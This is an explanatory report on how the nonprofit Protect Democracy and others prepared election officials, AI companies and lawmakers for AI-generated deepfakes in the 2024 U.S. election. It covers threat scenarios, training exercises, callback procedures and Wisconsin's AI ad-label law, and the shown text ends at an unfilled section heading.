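# Protect Democracy's work preparing election officials for AI-generated deepfakes in 2024

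## What is Protect Democracy, and what did it publish about AI and the 2024 election?

Protect Democracy is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that works against what it sees as authoritarian threats to democracy in the United States. Ian Bassin, Justin Florence and Emily Loeb, lawyers who had served in the White House Counsel's Office under Barack Obama, founded it in November 2016. Between November 2023 and October 2024, the group published a small body of work on how artificial intelligence might affect the 2024 presidential election, including the risk of deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people or places. Most of that work describes election officials as people in danger, but the group addressed very little of it to them.

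In *Interview with Justin Florence (Protect Democracy)* (Skyler Reid, 2023), Florence said the group picks a goal and then combines whatever tools suit it, including lawsuits, policy drafting, coalition-building, software, research and press work. It had almost 100 staff at the time of the interview, in March 2023. Florence claimed a share of the credit for the Electoral Count Reform Act, the December 2022 law that rewrote the rules for how Congress counts presidential electors' votes. The group also runs a defamation programme, which taught it a good deal about how lies affect election workers before it wrote much about AI. Its lawyers represent, free of charge, election workers falsely accused of fraud. Two of those clients, Ruby Freeman and Wandrea' ArShaye Moss of Georgia, won $148 million in damages from Rudy Giuliani in December 2023.

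Two legal entities share the name Protect Democracy, according to the group's website. Protect Democracy Project is a charity, and Protect Democracy United is a "social welfare organization", a tax status that allows more lobbying.

Nicole Schneidman, who heads Protect Democracy's technology and data governance team, trained in law and business and came from Facebook. According to Protect Democracy's staff page, she led a team there that represented the needs of community leaders as the company developed its Groups product and the product's integrity policies. That background may help explain why Protect Democracy's most detailed advice on AI went to technology companies.

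### VoteShield, the existing link to election offices

Protect Democracy works most closely with election offices through its VoteShield software. After reports in 2017 that Russia had probed American election systems the year before, the group's staff asked security specialists what worried them most. The specialists said tampering with voter registration databases. An intruder who changed a voter's address could cause that voter trouble at the polling place or send a mail ballot to the wrong house. VoteShield was the result, and Protect Democracy says Quinn Raymond co-founded the program in 2017.

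Protect Democracy's *VoteShield and BallotShield* (2021) explains how VoteShield works. Each state's voter file is public to some degree. VoteShield takes in a fresh copy every week or month, compares it record by record with the previous copy, and checks the changes against past trends. If a state usually logs about 6,000 address changes a week and then logs 60,000, the program sends an alert. It also sends one if removals fall unusually heavily on one group of voters, or if one county's changes look unlike the rest of the state's. The group's analysts and the partner election officials then work out whether the changes reflect an attack, a clerical mistake or nothing significant. A sister program, BallotShield, similarly monitors mail ballot requests and returns.

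VoteShield covered 19 states in the 2020 election season. Florence told Reid that by March 2023 it covered 155 million voter records and the group was working with 24 states.

Protect Democracy's examples from 2020 are more modest than its claim to have "protected" those databases. In one swing state, officials had wrongly marked tens of thousands of voters as inactive. The secretary of state's office spotted the error and told the group, which used VoteShield to confirm that the state put the voters back. In another case, BallotShield showed that a large jurisdiction was processing ballot applications slowly, and the state's elections director replied that extra help was already on its way. These were checks on work that officials were already doing, but the officials seem to have valued them. Iowa's secretary of state nominated the partnership for a national award, and Michigan's elections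 director called the analysis "unparalleled".

VoteShield analyzes database records, so it can't detect deepfakes such as a fake recording of a county clerk. Protect Democracy now presents the program as itself a use of AI on its page *Technology, data & democracy*. VoteShield gave the group regular contact with state election staff, including a weekly meeting with Michigan's staff before the 2020 vote. Few advocacy groups had a better way to get advice about AI to the people who would need it.

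### Who runs American elections

States run U.S. elections. The federal government offers support but sets few rules, according to The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 Battleground States Are Preparing for AI Election Threats*, so preparations for AI varied widely from state to state. There is no national list of voters; states, and often localities, keep their own, according to the Brennan Center's *Attacks on Voter Rolls and How to Protect Them* (2024).

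Within each state, county, city and town offices do most of the practical work. There are thousands of them across the country. Some have a full staff with its own security specialists, while others have only a clerk who also handles property records. According to the German Marshall Fund's *ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (2024), election officials began as administrators and logisticians, then had to become communicators and legal analysts after the disputed 2000 election, cybersecurity experts after 2016, and sources of public health guidance in 2020, often with little or no extra money. Rodriguez, Carpenter and Marsden (2024), in *Deceive, Disrupt, Deny*, cite an estimate that at least 23% of election workers in 2024 would be handling their first presidential election.

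This matters for deepfakes because a fake can target voters in a single county. If a cloned voice tells those voters that their polling place has moved, the county's election staff will know the right address, and local reporters will call them.

### The terms, and what had changed since 2020

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made it familiar to the public. Synthetic media is audio, images or video that generative AI has produced or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person or place in something that did not happen. News reports often use the word only for video, as PBS did in covering state election officials' worries before 2024, but a cloned voice on the telephone is also a deepfake.

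AI was already part of American elections before 2024, but Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) identifies two changes since the 2020 presidential race. The models had improved so much that even computer scientists could not always tell their output from the real thing by eye, and far more people could use them. People who make images or text through a company's own service are subject to its rules and filters, but someone who downloads an open model, such as Meta's LLaMA-2, can retrain it to get around them.

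The group illustrated the change with an old hoax. During Kentucky's election for governor in 2019 (the group gives the year as 2018), a Twitter user boasted of shredding a box of Republican ballots. The post spread widely and fed mistrust of the result, but it had no picture, and the group judged its effect limited. The group then showed two synthetic images, one from an early 2021 model and one from late 2023, each made in a few minutes with free online tools, and asked whether the hoax would have done more damage with the better picture. This thought experiment doesn't prove anything about voters, but it does show how easy and cheap it had become to make such a picture.

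### What the group published, in order

- 3 November 2023: the threat analysis just described. Its main claim was that AI would amplify existing threats to the election and was unlikely to create new kinds.
- 4 December 2023: a lobbying registration. Wisconsin's official record, *Legislative Efforts*, lists Protect Democracy United in favour of Assembly Bill 664, on AI in political advertising. The only hours it logged on the bill, four of them, fall in the second half of 2024, after the bill had become law.
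- 11 March 2024: Protect Democracy's *The Shortlist* (2024), with four recommendations each for social media, messaging and generative AI companies. Some recommendations recur, which is how twelve become the "seven ways" of the full title.
- Late March 2024: Protect Democracy's *Three reasons Wisconsin's approach to AI is a model for other states*, a short article in praise of the new law, which requires labels on political ads that contain synthetic audio or video.
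- October 2024: *Deceive, Disrupt, Deny*, a guide to tactics for undermining the election. Its contents page lists fourteen tactics, and deepfakes are not among them. Generative AI comes up in a sentence on public records requests.

Two dates in Protect Democracy's own material are wrong. One staff page dates *The Shortlist* to 5 June 2023, which cannot be right because the main text, *Tech Platforms' Consequential Choices in the "Year of Elections"*, cites news stories from January and February 2024. The election law scholar Rick Hasen (2024) also linked to it as new on 12 March 2024, in a post headed *The Shortlist*. Protect Democracy also wrote that the Wisconsin law would apply from November 2024, but the Wisconsin Legislature gives the effective date as 23 March, two days after enactment.

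Press and speaking appearances add little on AI. Beihl (2024) covered the October guide in *Radio Report & Podcast for Oct. 24, 2024*, focusing on hand counts and election-day mishaps that turn into conspiracy theories. Chris Crawford of Protect Democracy joined a pre-election webinar on election security and misinformation, which the organisers advertised to churches on their *Events & Trainings* page.

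### What it addressed to election officials

In the November 2023 analysis, Protect Democracy listed "equipping election officials with training on how to prepare for generative AI" among the strategies available before the vote. No handbook, briefing or course on AI for election officials appears under the group's name, and there is no other public sign that it provided that training. The threat analysis closes with an appeal to "the pro-democracy movement", *The Shortlist* is addressed to technology companies, and the Wisconsin article is addressed to state lawmakers. The October guide comes closest to advising officials. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues note that some offices have coped with floods of records requests by issuing standard guidance or hiring temporary staff, but they mainly explain officials' problems to outsiders.

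Protect Democracy convened the National Task Force on Election Crises, a panel of about 50 experts, in 2019 and still lists it among its initiatives. In 2020, the Task Force sent election officials recommendations on voting during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups. AI does not appear in the titles on the Task Force's *News & Resources* page for the weeks around the 2024 election, which deal with matters such as lawsuits over results and the presidential transition.

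The National Task Force on Election Crises discussed deepfakes in one paper, *Disinformation and Foreign Interference, Susceptibility and Resilience* (2024), which it wrote with the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity. The paper reviews recent elections abroad and lists the media, political leaders and civil society as its intended readers. Its one piece of direct advice to election officials is to move their websites to .gov addresses, or to publicise the move if they have already made it, because foreign operators clone official-looking sites. This is sensible, since only government bodies can register a .gov address, but it addresses fake websites, and an office that followed it could still have no plan for a fake recording of its director.

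VoteShield's staff were in touch with state offices, and someone may well have privately explained the risk of voice cloning to an official, but there is no record of such a conversation.

Other organisations did write for election officials, and their work can easily be mistaken for Protect Democracy's. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Adler, 2024), written for the Bipartisan Policy Center, reports on five exercises in five states. The Center belongs to the Task Force, but the exercises were not a Task Force project. States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* lists practical steps for officials, starting with staff training, which Protect Democracy had called for. The German Marshall Fund's handbook was also written for officials.

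### Its AI work now

Protect Democracy has since brought this work together in a programme called the *AI for Democracy Action Lab*. The lab helps develop AI tools for civic use, with state and local governments among its partners, and drafts policy against AI-assisted threats to democracy. A recent job notice, *Tech Policy Strategist (AI for Democracy Action Lab)*, lists mass surveillance first among the campaigns the new hire would run, then defending election infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and then content provenance (ways to trace where a piece of media came from).

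## How did it expect AI fakes to harm voters and election workers?

In a November 2023 analysis, Protect Democracy called AI "an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause". It meant that AI would worsen disinformation campaigns, voter suppression, harassment of election officials, cyberattacks on election systems and disruption after the vote, but probably wouldn't create new kinds of election interference.

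The group argued that generative AI could help with any of these wherever the speed, scale or quality of content made a difference. It didn't define those terms, but their meaning is fairly clear: a hoaxer can respond to events as they happen, one person can produce thousands of different messages, and a fake voice or picture can pass for a real one.

Many others held this view. The Brennan Center had written that AI's risks to election security "mirror those cautioned against over the past two decades". In January 2024, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) told election officials that generative AI would probably amplify existing risks without introducing new ones. In CyberScoop's *Training days*, Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, called AI "just a new method of expanding the challenge".

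Protect Democracy expected AI to make existing harms noticeably worse, but not to create new kinds of harm. The prediction of no new kinds is hard to disprove, because almost any harm done with AI can be described as a worse version of an old one. The prediction that existing harms would get noticeably worse is the one worth testing, but the group never estimated how much worse they would get.

### Why 2024 looked vulnerable

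Protect Democracy listed five conditions that might make the 2024 election especially easy to attack with AI. One was the state of the internet, where people had scattered across new and niche platforms, short videos (harder to analyse than text) were taking over, and layoffs had shrunk the teams that enforced platforms' rules. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) supports this, citing a count by the advocacy group Free Press that found X, Meta and YouTube had together removed 17 policies against hate and misinformation.

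Election offices were another weak point, since they were already overstretched and faced growing threats. The group also pointed to the few persuadable voters in swing states who can decide a presidential race. An effort to keep a single community in one of those states from voting could have national consequences. Russia, Iran and China also had a motive to interfere, because American policy towards Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan seemed to depend on who won.

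The remaining condition was the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest person gains when the public, knowing that fakes exist, doubts true evidence. A candidate caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake. Viewers may dismiss genuine footage that an election office publishes of its count. The group expected people who had rarely questioned audio or pictures to start doing so. Unlike the other four conditions, which would help a hoaxer without AI just as much, this one grows with AI, and it is the closest the analysis comes to a new threat.

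Evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. But this worked less well against video than against written reports, which is a problem for the theory because deepfakes should make video the easiest evidence to deny. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. They argue that politicians have always denied inconvenient facts, and that whether a denial works depends mostly on how much people already trust the politician. Warnings about AI may also do some of the damage. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found that giving people information about generative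 AI made news less believable to them.

### The scenarios

Protect Democracy described each scenario in a sentence or two at most, and it rarely named a likely culprit. In most cases the culprit could be a foreign agency, a domestic political operative or a bored troll.

The most developed scenario is the robocall, an automated phone call that plays the same message to many people. Campaigns to suppress the votes of marginalised communities had used robocalls before. With AI, the caller could clone the voice of a trusted local leader and give voters false polling instructions. Anyone who believed the call might go to the wrong place or miss the vote. The fake audio would also be cheap to make. According to the Brennan Center, the imitation of President Biden used in a January 2024 robocall reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to create.

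Another scenario involves surveillance video of drop boxes, the secure containers where voters leave completed mail ballots. Some of this footage is public, and a hoaxer could alter it to show, for instance, one person depositing a thick stack of ballots, then post it for people who already suspect fraud. The fake would damage confidence in the result and harm the local officials who ran the drop box.

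Forged paperwork could do similar damage after the polls close. The group imagined misleading records of the vote count or of certification, the official sign-off on the result. CISA also warned of convincing fake election records. An election office can compare a forgery with the original, but that takes time, and a losing candidate could use the delay to cast doubt on the result.

Public records requests can be used to take up election staff's time, because anyone may ask a government office for documents and the office has to deal with the request. Election officials had already faced overwhelming numbers of these requests, which fed baseless claims of fraud. The group warned that generative AI could write them "in real-time at unprecedented scale". CISA described a telephone version, in which attackers use AI-written scripts and cloned voices to swamp a call centre with fake voter calls.

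The group named harassment of election officials as an existing tactic that AI could strengthen, but gave no example of how. CISA said someone could make a compromising deepfake video of an official, or imitate the official's voice to spread false statements about election security. It said AI could also help a harasser gather scattered public information about an official and publish it (doxing).

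### Why it played down the "October surprise"

Protect Democracy thought AI would do most harm by scaling up methods that already worked, and that this could happen before, during or after election day. It warned against focusing on any single use of AI, including the "October surprise" that most people who worried about deepfakes in 2023 pictured, in which a convincing fake of a candidate is released in the last days of the campaign and changes who wins. Preparing for one such video would do little to help an election office deal with forged tallies a week after the vote.

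Recent experience supports this advice. Bill Ekblad, a Minnesota election security official, told CyberScoop that election workers faced a deluge of physical threats in 2020 rather than a repeat of the foreign influence operations of 2016.

Research on persuasion, which the group didn't cite, also casts doubt on the October surprise scenario. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. They also discuss the best-known late fake, an audio clip that spread in Slovakia two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be plotting fraud. He lost, but they think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both his defeat and the clip's popularity.

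### What a picture would have added in Kentucky

The group's only worked example is the Kentucky tweet about shredded ballots. In that 2019 election, the Republican governor, Matt Bevin, trailed Democrat Andy Beshear by just over 5,000 of more than 1.4 million votes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Matt Bevin concedes Kentucky governor’s race* (2019).

The man who posted the tweet had 19 followers and had misspelled Louisville in his location tag, according to The New York Times' *Close Election in Kentucky Was Ripe for Twitter* (2019). The secretary of state's office noticed the tweet and alerted Twitter, which quickly took it down, but other users had already saved a screenshot. VineSight, a company that tracks online disinformation, found more than 3,800 accounts posting the screenshot, at least 2,350 of which looked like bots. State officials told ProPublica that there was no evidence anyone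 had shredded ballots. Twitter still refused to remove the screenshots, saying they didn't break its rules.

The hoax spread widely even though it had no picture and contained a visible clue that it was false. Bevin was claiming without evidence that officials had illegally counted thousands of absentee ballots, and VineSight's chief executive thought the tweet was more effective because it resembled that claim, KUOW reported. Another false claim that week took even less effort. A Twitter user with a verified account shared a radio station's article about new voting machines as if it explained the result, but the article was at least 15 years old, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Social posts blame election results on unsubstantiated fraud* (2019).

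A realistic photograph would probably have made little difference to the accounts already spreading the claim, but it might have mattered more to people waiting for proof. Jason Nemes, a Republican state legislator, said that overturning an election takes "the goods" and that his side didn't seem to have them. A good fake of shredded ballots could have passed for such evidence for a day or two, while Bevin was refusing to concede. He conceded nine days after the election, once a recheck of the totals had barely changed the result.

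A photograph would also have given officials something to check. Justin Levitt, an election law professor, told the Associated Press that such fraud claims are nearly impossible to verify because they contain no details. A picture of ballots has details, such as the ballot design, and the small number of absentee ballots in Kentucky would also have helped. The Kentucky Secretary of State's *Absentee Voting* (2019) limits mail ballots to groups such as soldiers, students living away and people who are old or ill. Only 1.7 percent of Kentuckians voted absentee in 2018, according to the Sightline Institute (2020). At that rate, the 2019 election would have produced about 24,000 absentee ballots, or roughly 200 for each of the state's 120 counties, so a county clerk would surely have noticed a missing box.

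### Does a more realistic fake persuade more people?

The Kentucky comparison is based on the assumption that a more realistic picture makes a lie more believable, which many researchers doubt. In *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, a guide for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman and Jackson (2024) concluded from earlier studies that realism is often not the main reason people believe something. Repetition, an appealing story, apparent authority, group loyalty and the viewer's state of mind can all matter more.

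Their main examples are two wartime deepfakes, one of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy and one of Russia's Vladimir Putin. Hackers got the videos onto television news, but neither seemed to persuade many people, perhaps because viewers trusted the national authorities who exposed them. Two cases are weak evidence, and a county clerk can't spread a denial as widely as a president can.

Simon and Altay make a fuller case against concerns about both the scale and the quality of AI fakes. A fake has no effect until somebody sees it, and people's attention is limited. Those who consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out, and the internet already has more than enough for them. As for quality, hoaxers have had Photoshop for decades and still rely on old photos with false captions because crude fakes work. Viewers also consider the source, so a blurry phone clip shared by the BBC will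 have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger. The review cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to err by doubting true news.

They concede that some hoaxers will switch from cruder methods to deepfakes now that a convincing one takes minutes to make, and that nobody yet knows whether deepfakes will persuade more people. They also concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information is circulating. This matters for local elections, because a voter may have only one or two places to find out where a precinct votes.

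These arguments weaken the drop-box video and forged tallies scenarios the most. People who are sure of fraud will accept much weaker evidence, and many others will wait to hear from a source they trust. The arguments weaken the robocall scenario less. Simon and Altay say that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy, but a cloned voice uses the trust that listeners already have in somebody else. It exploits apparent authority, which is on Bateman and Jackson's own list. Research showing that advertisements rarely change votes is also a poor guide to whether voters would believe a wrong polling place address, because they have no party loyalty to an address.

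Some of the harm to election workers doesn't depend on persuading the public. A thousand machine-written records requests take up staff time even if everyone suspects their source. A sexual deepfake can humiliate and frighten an official even if no viewer believes it is real. The amplifier claim is strongest for harms like these, where AI saves an attacker labour, and weakest where it relies on more lifelike pictures.

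Newer research suggests that the group's two synthetic images drew attention to the wrong medium. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. The review found that AI-written text is a more immediate and persuasive risk than AI images, which people have become better at doubting. Forged records and fake correspondence may therefore deserve more concern than a fake photograph of shredded ballots. However, most of the trials tested short passages under controlled conditions, so the findings may not apply to a forged county document released during a disputed count.

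## What did it recommend to election officials, AI companies and lawmakers?

Protect Democracy gave technology companies detailed advice and election officials almost none. Its suggestions in November 2023 included training for election officials, digital signatures for campaigns and journalists, and "pre-bunking" (warning people about a false claim or a trick before they encounter it) for particular communities of voters. All three measures could help election offices, but other organisations worked out how election offices could use them.

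### Training with staged fakes

Arizona ran the best-documented training. On 15 and 16 December 2023, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes held a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through their response to an invented emergency. He ran it with the Brennan Center; the Elections Group, which advises election offices; and the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology.

The exercise opened with a deepfake video of Fontes making routine remarks. CyberScoop reported that the organisers had to prompt the audience hard before anyone realised it was fake. Other fakes showed a local official speaking fluent German, which the official had never learned, and someone from an election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage. In a voice-cloned phone call, a state official seemed to ask for the passwords to voter registration databases. A fake image showed the state's election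 security chief, Michael Moore, planting a bomb at the company that prints Arizona's ballots.

*How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two days worked. People came from 14 of Arizona's 15 counties, and most joined one of ten teams, each running an invented county. Every team had a budget for protections such as anti-phishing training or backup phones, but couldn't afford them all. A team that bought the anti-phishing training avoided the phishing attack. The organisers made all the fakes with free or cheap tools that needed no special skill.

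By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police. That is encouraging, but people will be suspicious after a day of being fooled, and the habit may not have lasted until November.

Arizona held more exercises in 2024, including one for journalists. Colorado also trained its county clerks. *States train election workers to identify AI manipulated materials* (Birkeland, 2024) describes a Colorado scenario in which a fake robocall told voters about a shooting at a polling place. The five exercises that Adler describes took place that spring and summer. Many states did less. In early 2024, CNN asked all 50 states about their plans for deepfakes. Of the 33 that replied, fewer than half named a specific training, policy or programme.

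### What to do about a fake order

Harris and colleagues used the lessons from Arizona to write a planner for election offices, which the three partner organisations published in May 2024. It gives steps for preparing for and responding to nine scenarios, including one in which someone uses a cloned voice to give orders to election workers.

Suppose a polling place supervisor gets a call on election day from someone who sounds exactly like the secretary of state and who orders the polls to close an hour early. In the planner's version, the fake is a voicemail saying that a court has ordered the polls to stay open for an extra hour. That is a more believable lie, because courts sometimes do extend voting hours, but an early closing would do more damage because it would turn voters away. The response is much the same for both:

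1. **Hang up and don't act on the order.** Colorado's secretary of state, Jena Griswold, told officials to hang up and call her office if anything seemed out of the ordinary, according to Reuters' *Pastors and secret codes* (2024).
2. **Call back on a known number.** The office should set up a number for checking unusual requests before the election and give it to every polling place. The supervisor shouldn't use a number that the caller supplies.
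3. **Log the call.** The supervisor writes down the time, the number and what the caller said, and saves any voicemail. Election officials rarely get a recording of a robocall, Amy Cohen of the National Association of State Election Directors told Reuters, so a saved message is valuable evidence.
4. **Alert other offices.** The state office can warn other counties, which may be getting the same call. The planner also tells the office to contact its attorney and the FBI.
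5. **Tell the public.** The office confirms the correct hours to its polling places, then posts them on its website and social media accounts and gives them to local reporters.

Calling back is the most important step because it works however good the voice clone is. The planner also suggests listening for robotic speech or odd inflections, but that will catch fewer fakes as the tools improve. Cohen recommends a secret code word as an extra check. Harris and colleagues say staff should agree on the word in person and change it from time to time.

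Calling back works only if someone can answer, and in another of the planner's scenarios, AI-generated calls jam an office's phone lines with plausible voter questions. Harris and colleagues therefore advise keeping internal lines separate from public ones. They also want offices to practise correcting a falsehood on their website and all their social media accounts in under 30 minutes.

Most of the steps above need only a phone list and some practice, but some of the planner's federal contacts are out of date. In 2024 it listed CISA for training, security assessments and regional election advisers, and the EI-ISAC, a centre through which election offices shared warnings about attacks. CISA cut back its election work in early 2025 and stopped funding the EI-ISAC. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service are separate from CISA and still take reports of crimes, but an office should check which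 CISA services are still available before including them in an emergency plan.

### Signatures and early warnings

A digital signature is a code that an office attaches to a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that office and that nobody has changed it since. States United suggests that officials consider signing their official images and video. Harris and colleagues advise offices to ask their vendors about similar protection for election records. This protection would help against the forged tallies that Protect Democracy worried about.

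A signature can prove that a document is authentic, but an unsigned recording may still be real. Signatures can't help someone listening to a phone call, and few voters will check them in other cases, so they will be more useful to reporters and other election offices.

Early warnings are easier for voters to use. In August 2024, the Illinois State Board of Elections began its first advertising campaign about election disinformation, on about 37 television and 270 radio stations, according to Reuters. Vermont's secretary of state released a video about deepfakes. The office's page *A.I. Deepfakes & Scams* gives the example of a fake saying that a polling place will be closed on election day, and tells voters to check with the state office or their town clerk.

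The example and the place to check are probably the most useful parts of that warning. Tulin and colleagues found that general information about AI can make people trust real news less, so only warning people that fakes are everywhere could do harm. States United also cautions officials that repeating a false claim to refute it can spread it further.

### The seven recommendations to technology companies

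Protect Democracy was much more specific with technology companies. *The Shortlist*, which Nicole Schneidman wrote, makes seven recommendations:

- Give election teams enough staff and money from at least six months before the election until Inauguration Day (all platforms).
- Direct users to official information about voting and results (all platforms).
- Limit how often an account can use features such as inviting, sharing and forwarding (social media and messaging).
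- Limit the reach of new and suspicious accounts (social media).
- Act sooner against networks of fake accounts (messaging).
- Mark synthetic audio and images in two ways, one that people can notice and one that software can read (generative AI).
- Ban the use of AI services to interfere with elections (generative AI).

Four of the recommendations apply to generative AI companies. The first is that a company should have an election team with people from product, policy, legal and operations, and should write down who makes decisions in a crisis. The report came out about eight weeks before the six-month mark, so a company without a team had to form one quickly.

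Protect Democracy wanted chatbots to send users to an authoritative source for official information and to refuse election questions they couldn't answer accurately and consistently. OpenAI had already announced that ChatGPT would direct people with questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State.

The third recommendation is to combine direct and indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure is a sign that people can see or hear, such as a label on a video. Protect Democracy admitted that visible watermarks were "unlikely to withstand bad actors' circumvention"; someone can crop one out. It therefore also asked for indirect disclosure, such as signed metadata (information attached to a file about its origin) or an invisible watermark. A social media company's software could then recognise a synthetic picture even after someone had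 removed the label.

That still leaves two gaps. First, Protect Democracy had itself pointed out that people can download open models and remove their safeguards, and anyone who does so can also leave out the marks. Second, a phone call carries sound without the file's metadata, and an invisible audio watermark helps only if someone checks for it. *The Shortlist* makes no recommendations to phone companies, even though the robocall was the group's most developed scenario.

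The last recommendation is to ban the use of AI services to spread falsehoods about election laws or processes, or to intimidate voters or election officials. Schneidman thought this mattered most in the terms for businesses that build products on a company's model, because those customers can produce and distribute fakes on a large scale. A written ban gives a company clear grounds for closing an account, but the company still has to find the abuse.

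### Why limit usage instead of removing posts?

Schneidman thought social media companies couldn't keep up by choosing which posts to remove, though most arguments about social media and elections are about that choice. In Protect Democracy's *This is much bigger than deplatforming*, she compares the approach to "trying to pick out snowflakes in an avalanche". It was also politically risky, because congressional Republicans were investigating how platforms moderated content and the Supreme Court was about to hear *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials pressing platforms to remove posts.

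Companies can enforce a usage limit without judging what a post says. If the limit is 50 group invitations a day, the 51st has to wait until the next day. Such limits also work on encrypted messaging services, where the company can't read the messages. WhatsApp, for example, restricted forwarding to five chats at a time in 2019.

The best evidence for limits comes from Facebook's internal research, which Protect Democracy cites from Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*. The original "Stop the Steal" group, which spread false claims that the 2020 election was stolen, reached 360,000 members in 24 hours, and 0.3% of users sent 30% of the invitations. In another case, one person sent 400,000 invitations to QAnon conspiracy groups in six months. A limit that most people would never notice would have slowed the invitations in both cases.

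Limits on each account are less useful against a hoax that many accounts share once each. The Kentucky tweet about shredded ballots spread through thousands of accounts, so such limits might have changed very little. Protect Democracy's other proposals, on suspicious accounts and fake networks, fit that case better. Protect Democracy also warned that generative AI makes fake networks harder to spot, because it can write the same message in many different ways.

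### What Wisconsin's law requires

Protect Democracy's legal advice centred on one state law, Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 664, which became 2023 Wisconsin Act 123. The act requires a label on certain political messages if generative AI substantially produced any of their audio or video. It doesn't cover text or still images.

The message must urge people to vote for or against a candidate, urge them to support or oppose a referendum, or count as "issue advocacy", meaning information about political or social issues put out to influence an election. It must also be paid for. The label rule builds on an older section of state law about communications "paid for by any contribution or disbursement", according to the Wisconsin Legislature's current text. In *Testimony on Senate Bill 644* (Quinn and Spreitzer, 2024), which concerns the Senate version of the bill, Romaine Quinn, one of the sponsors,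 listed the payers he had in mind, including candidates' committees, parties and political action committees.

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) sets the exact wording for disclosing AI in political ads. An audio ad must include the words "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and the end. A video must show a written label throughout each synthetic part: "This video content generated by AI", "This audio content generated by AI" or, if both are synthetic, "This content generated by AI". Anyone who intentionally leaves out the label can face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Broadcasters and websites that carry the ad aren't liable unless they are also the committee behind it, and the state Ethics Commission can make limited exceptions. The law took effect on 23 March 2024, according to the official memo on the Act, *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence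 Used in Political Advertising* (Hurley, 2024).

The label shows how an ad was made, but not whether it is honest. Clinton Anderson, a state representative who supported the bill, inadvertently demonstrated this in his written testimony to the Senate committee, an ordinary statement of support that ended with a note that he had generated it using AI.

### Protect Democracy's part in passing it

Edgar Lin, the group's Wisconsin policy strategist, spoke for the bill at its Assembly hearing on 9 January 2024. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Record of Committee Proceedings* (2024) shows that he was the only non-legislator to appear in favour and that nobody appeared against. The committee later backed the bill 8–0.

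The record doesn't include what Lin said, but he made his case on television while the Legislature was considering the bill. In PBS Wisconsin's *Edgar Lin on Regulating AI in Political Advertisements*, he argued that people are used to trusting what they see and hear, and that detection tools will never keep up with the fakes. He called labels "incredibly important" but only one tool among several.

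The group seems to have had little influence over the result. Ten organisations reported 66 hours of lobbying on the bill, according to State of Wisconsin's *Assembly Bill 664*. The Wisconsin Broadcasters Association reported 26 of those hours, while Protect Democracy United reported four, all after the bill had passed. Senator Mark Spreitzer thanked the broadcasters for working with the sponsors to place liability on the committee that buys an ad rather than the station that runs it.

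### Are labels safer than bans in court?

The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. Protect Democracy argued that a law requiring labels was more likely to survive a challenge than a ban on synthetic content, "no matter how narrow". California soon tested part of that argument by passing laws of both kinds in 2024.

AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024). AB 2655 required large platforms to block some deceptive content and label more of it. AB 2355 was closer to Wisconsin's law. It required political committees to disclose AI-generated or substantially altered content in their ads, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's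 *Political advertisements* (2024).

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez put most of AB 2839 on hold because it probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2025 he struck it down. He also ruled against AB 2655, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

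These rulings support Protect Democracy's view of bans, but they also show that a label requirement can fail in court. AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a label, but the judge objected that the required text could be large enough to fill the screen and obscure the message. His 2024 order left in place the requirement that audio-only messages include a spoken disclosure, which resembles Wisconsin's rule for audio ads. Wisconsin's video label only has to be readable, so it looks legally safer than California's parody label. But Kohls's case didn't involve AB 2355, so it didn't settle whether a state can require labels on committees' AI ads.

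Some legislators are still proposing bans. A 2026 Maryland bill would punish election deepfakes with up to five years in prison. Reason Foundation objects in *Maryland's proposed deepfake criminalization threatens the First Amendment* (2026) that the bill's definitions are subjective.

### Would the law catch an anonymous fake about voting?

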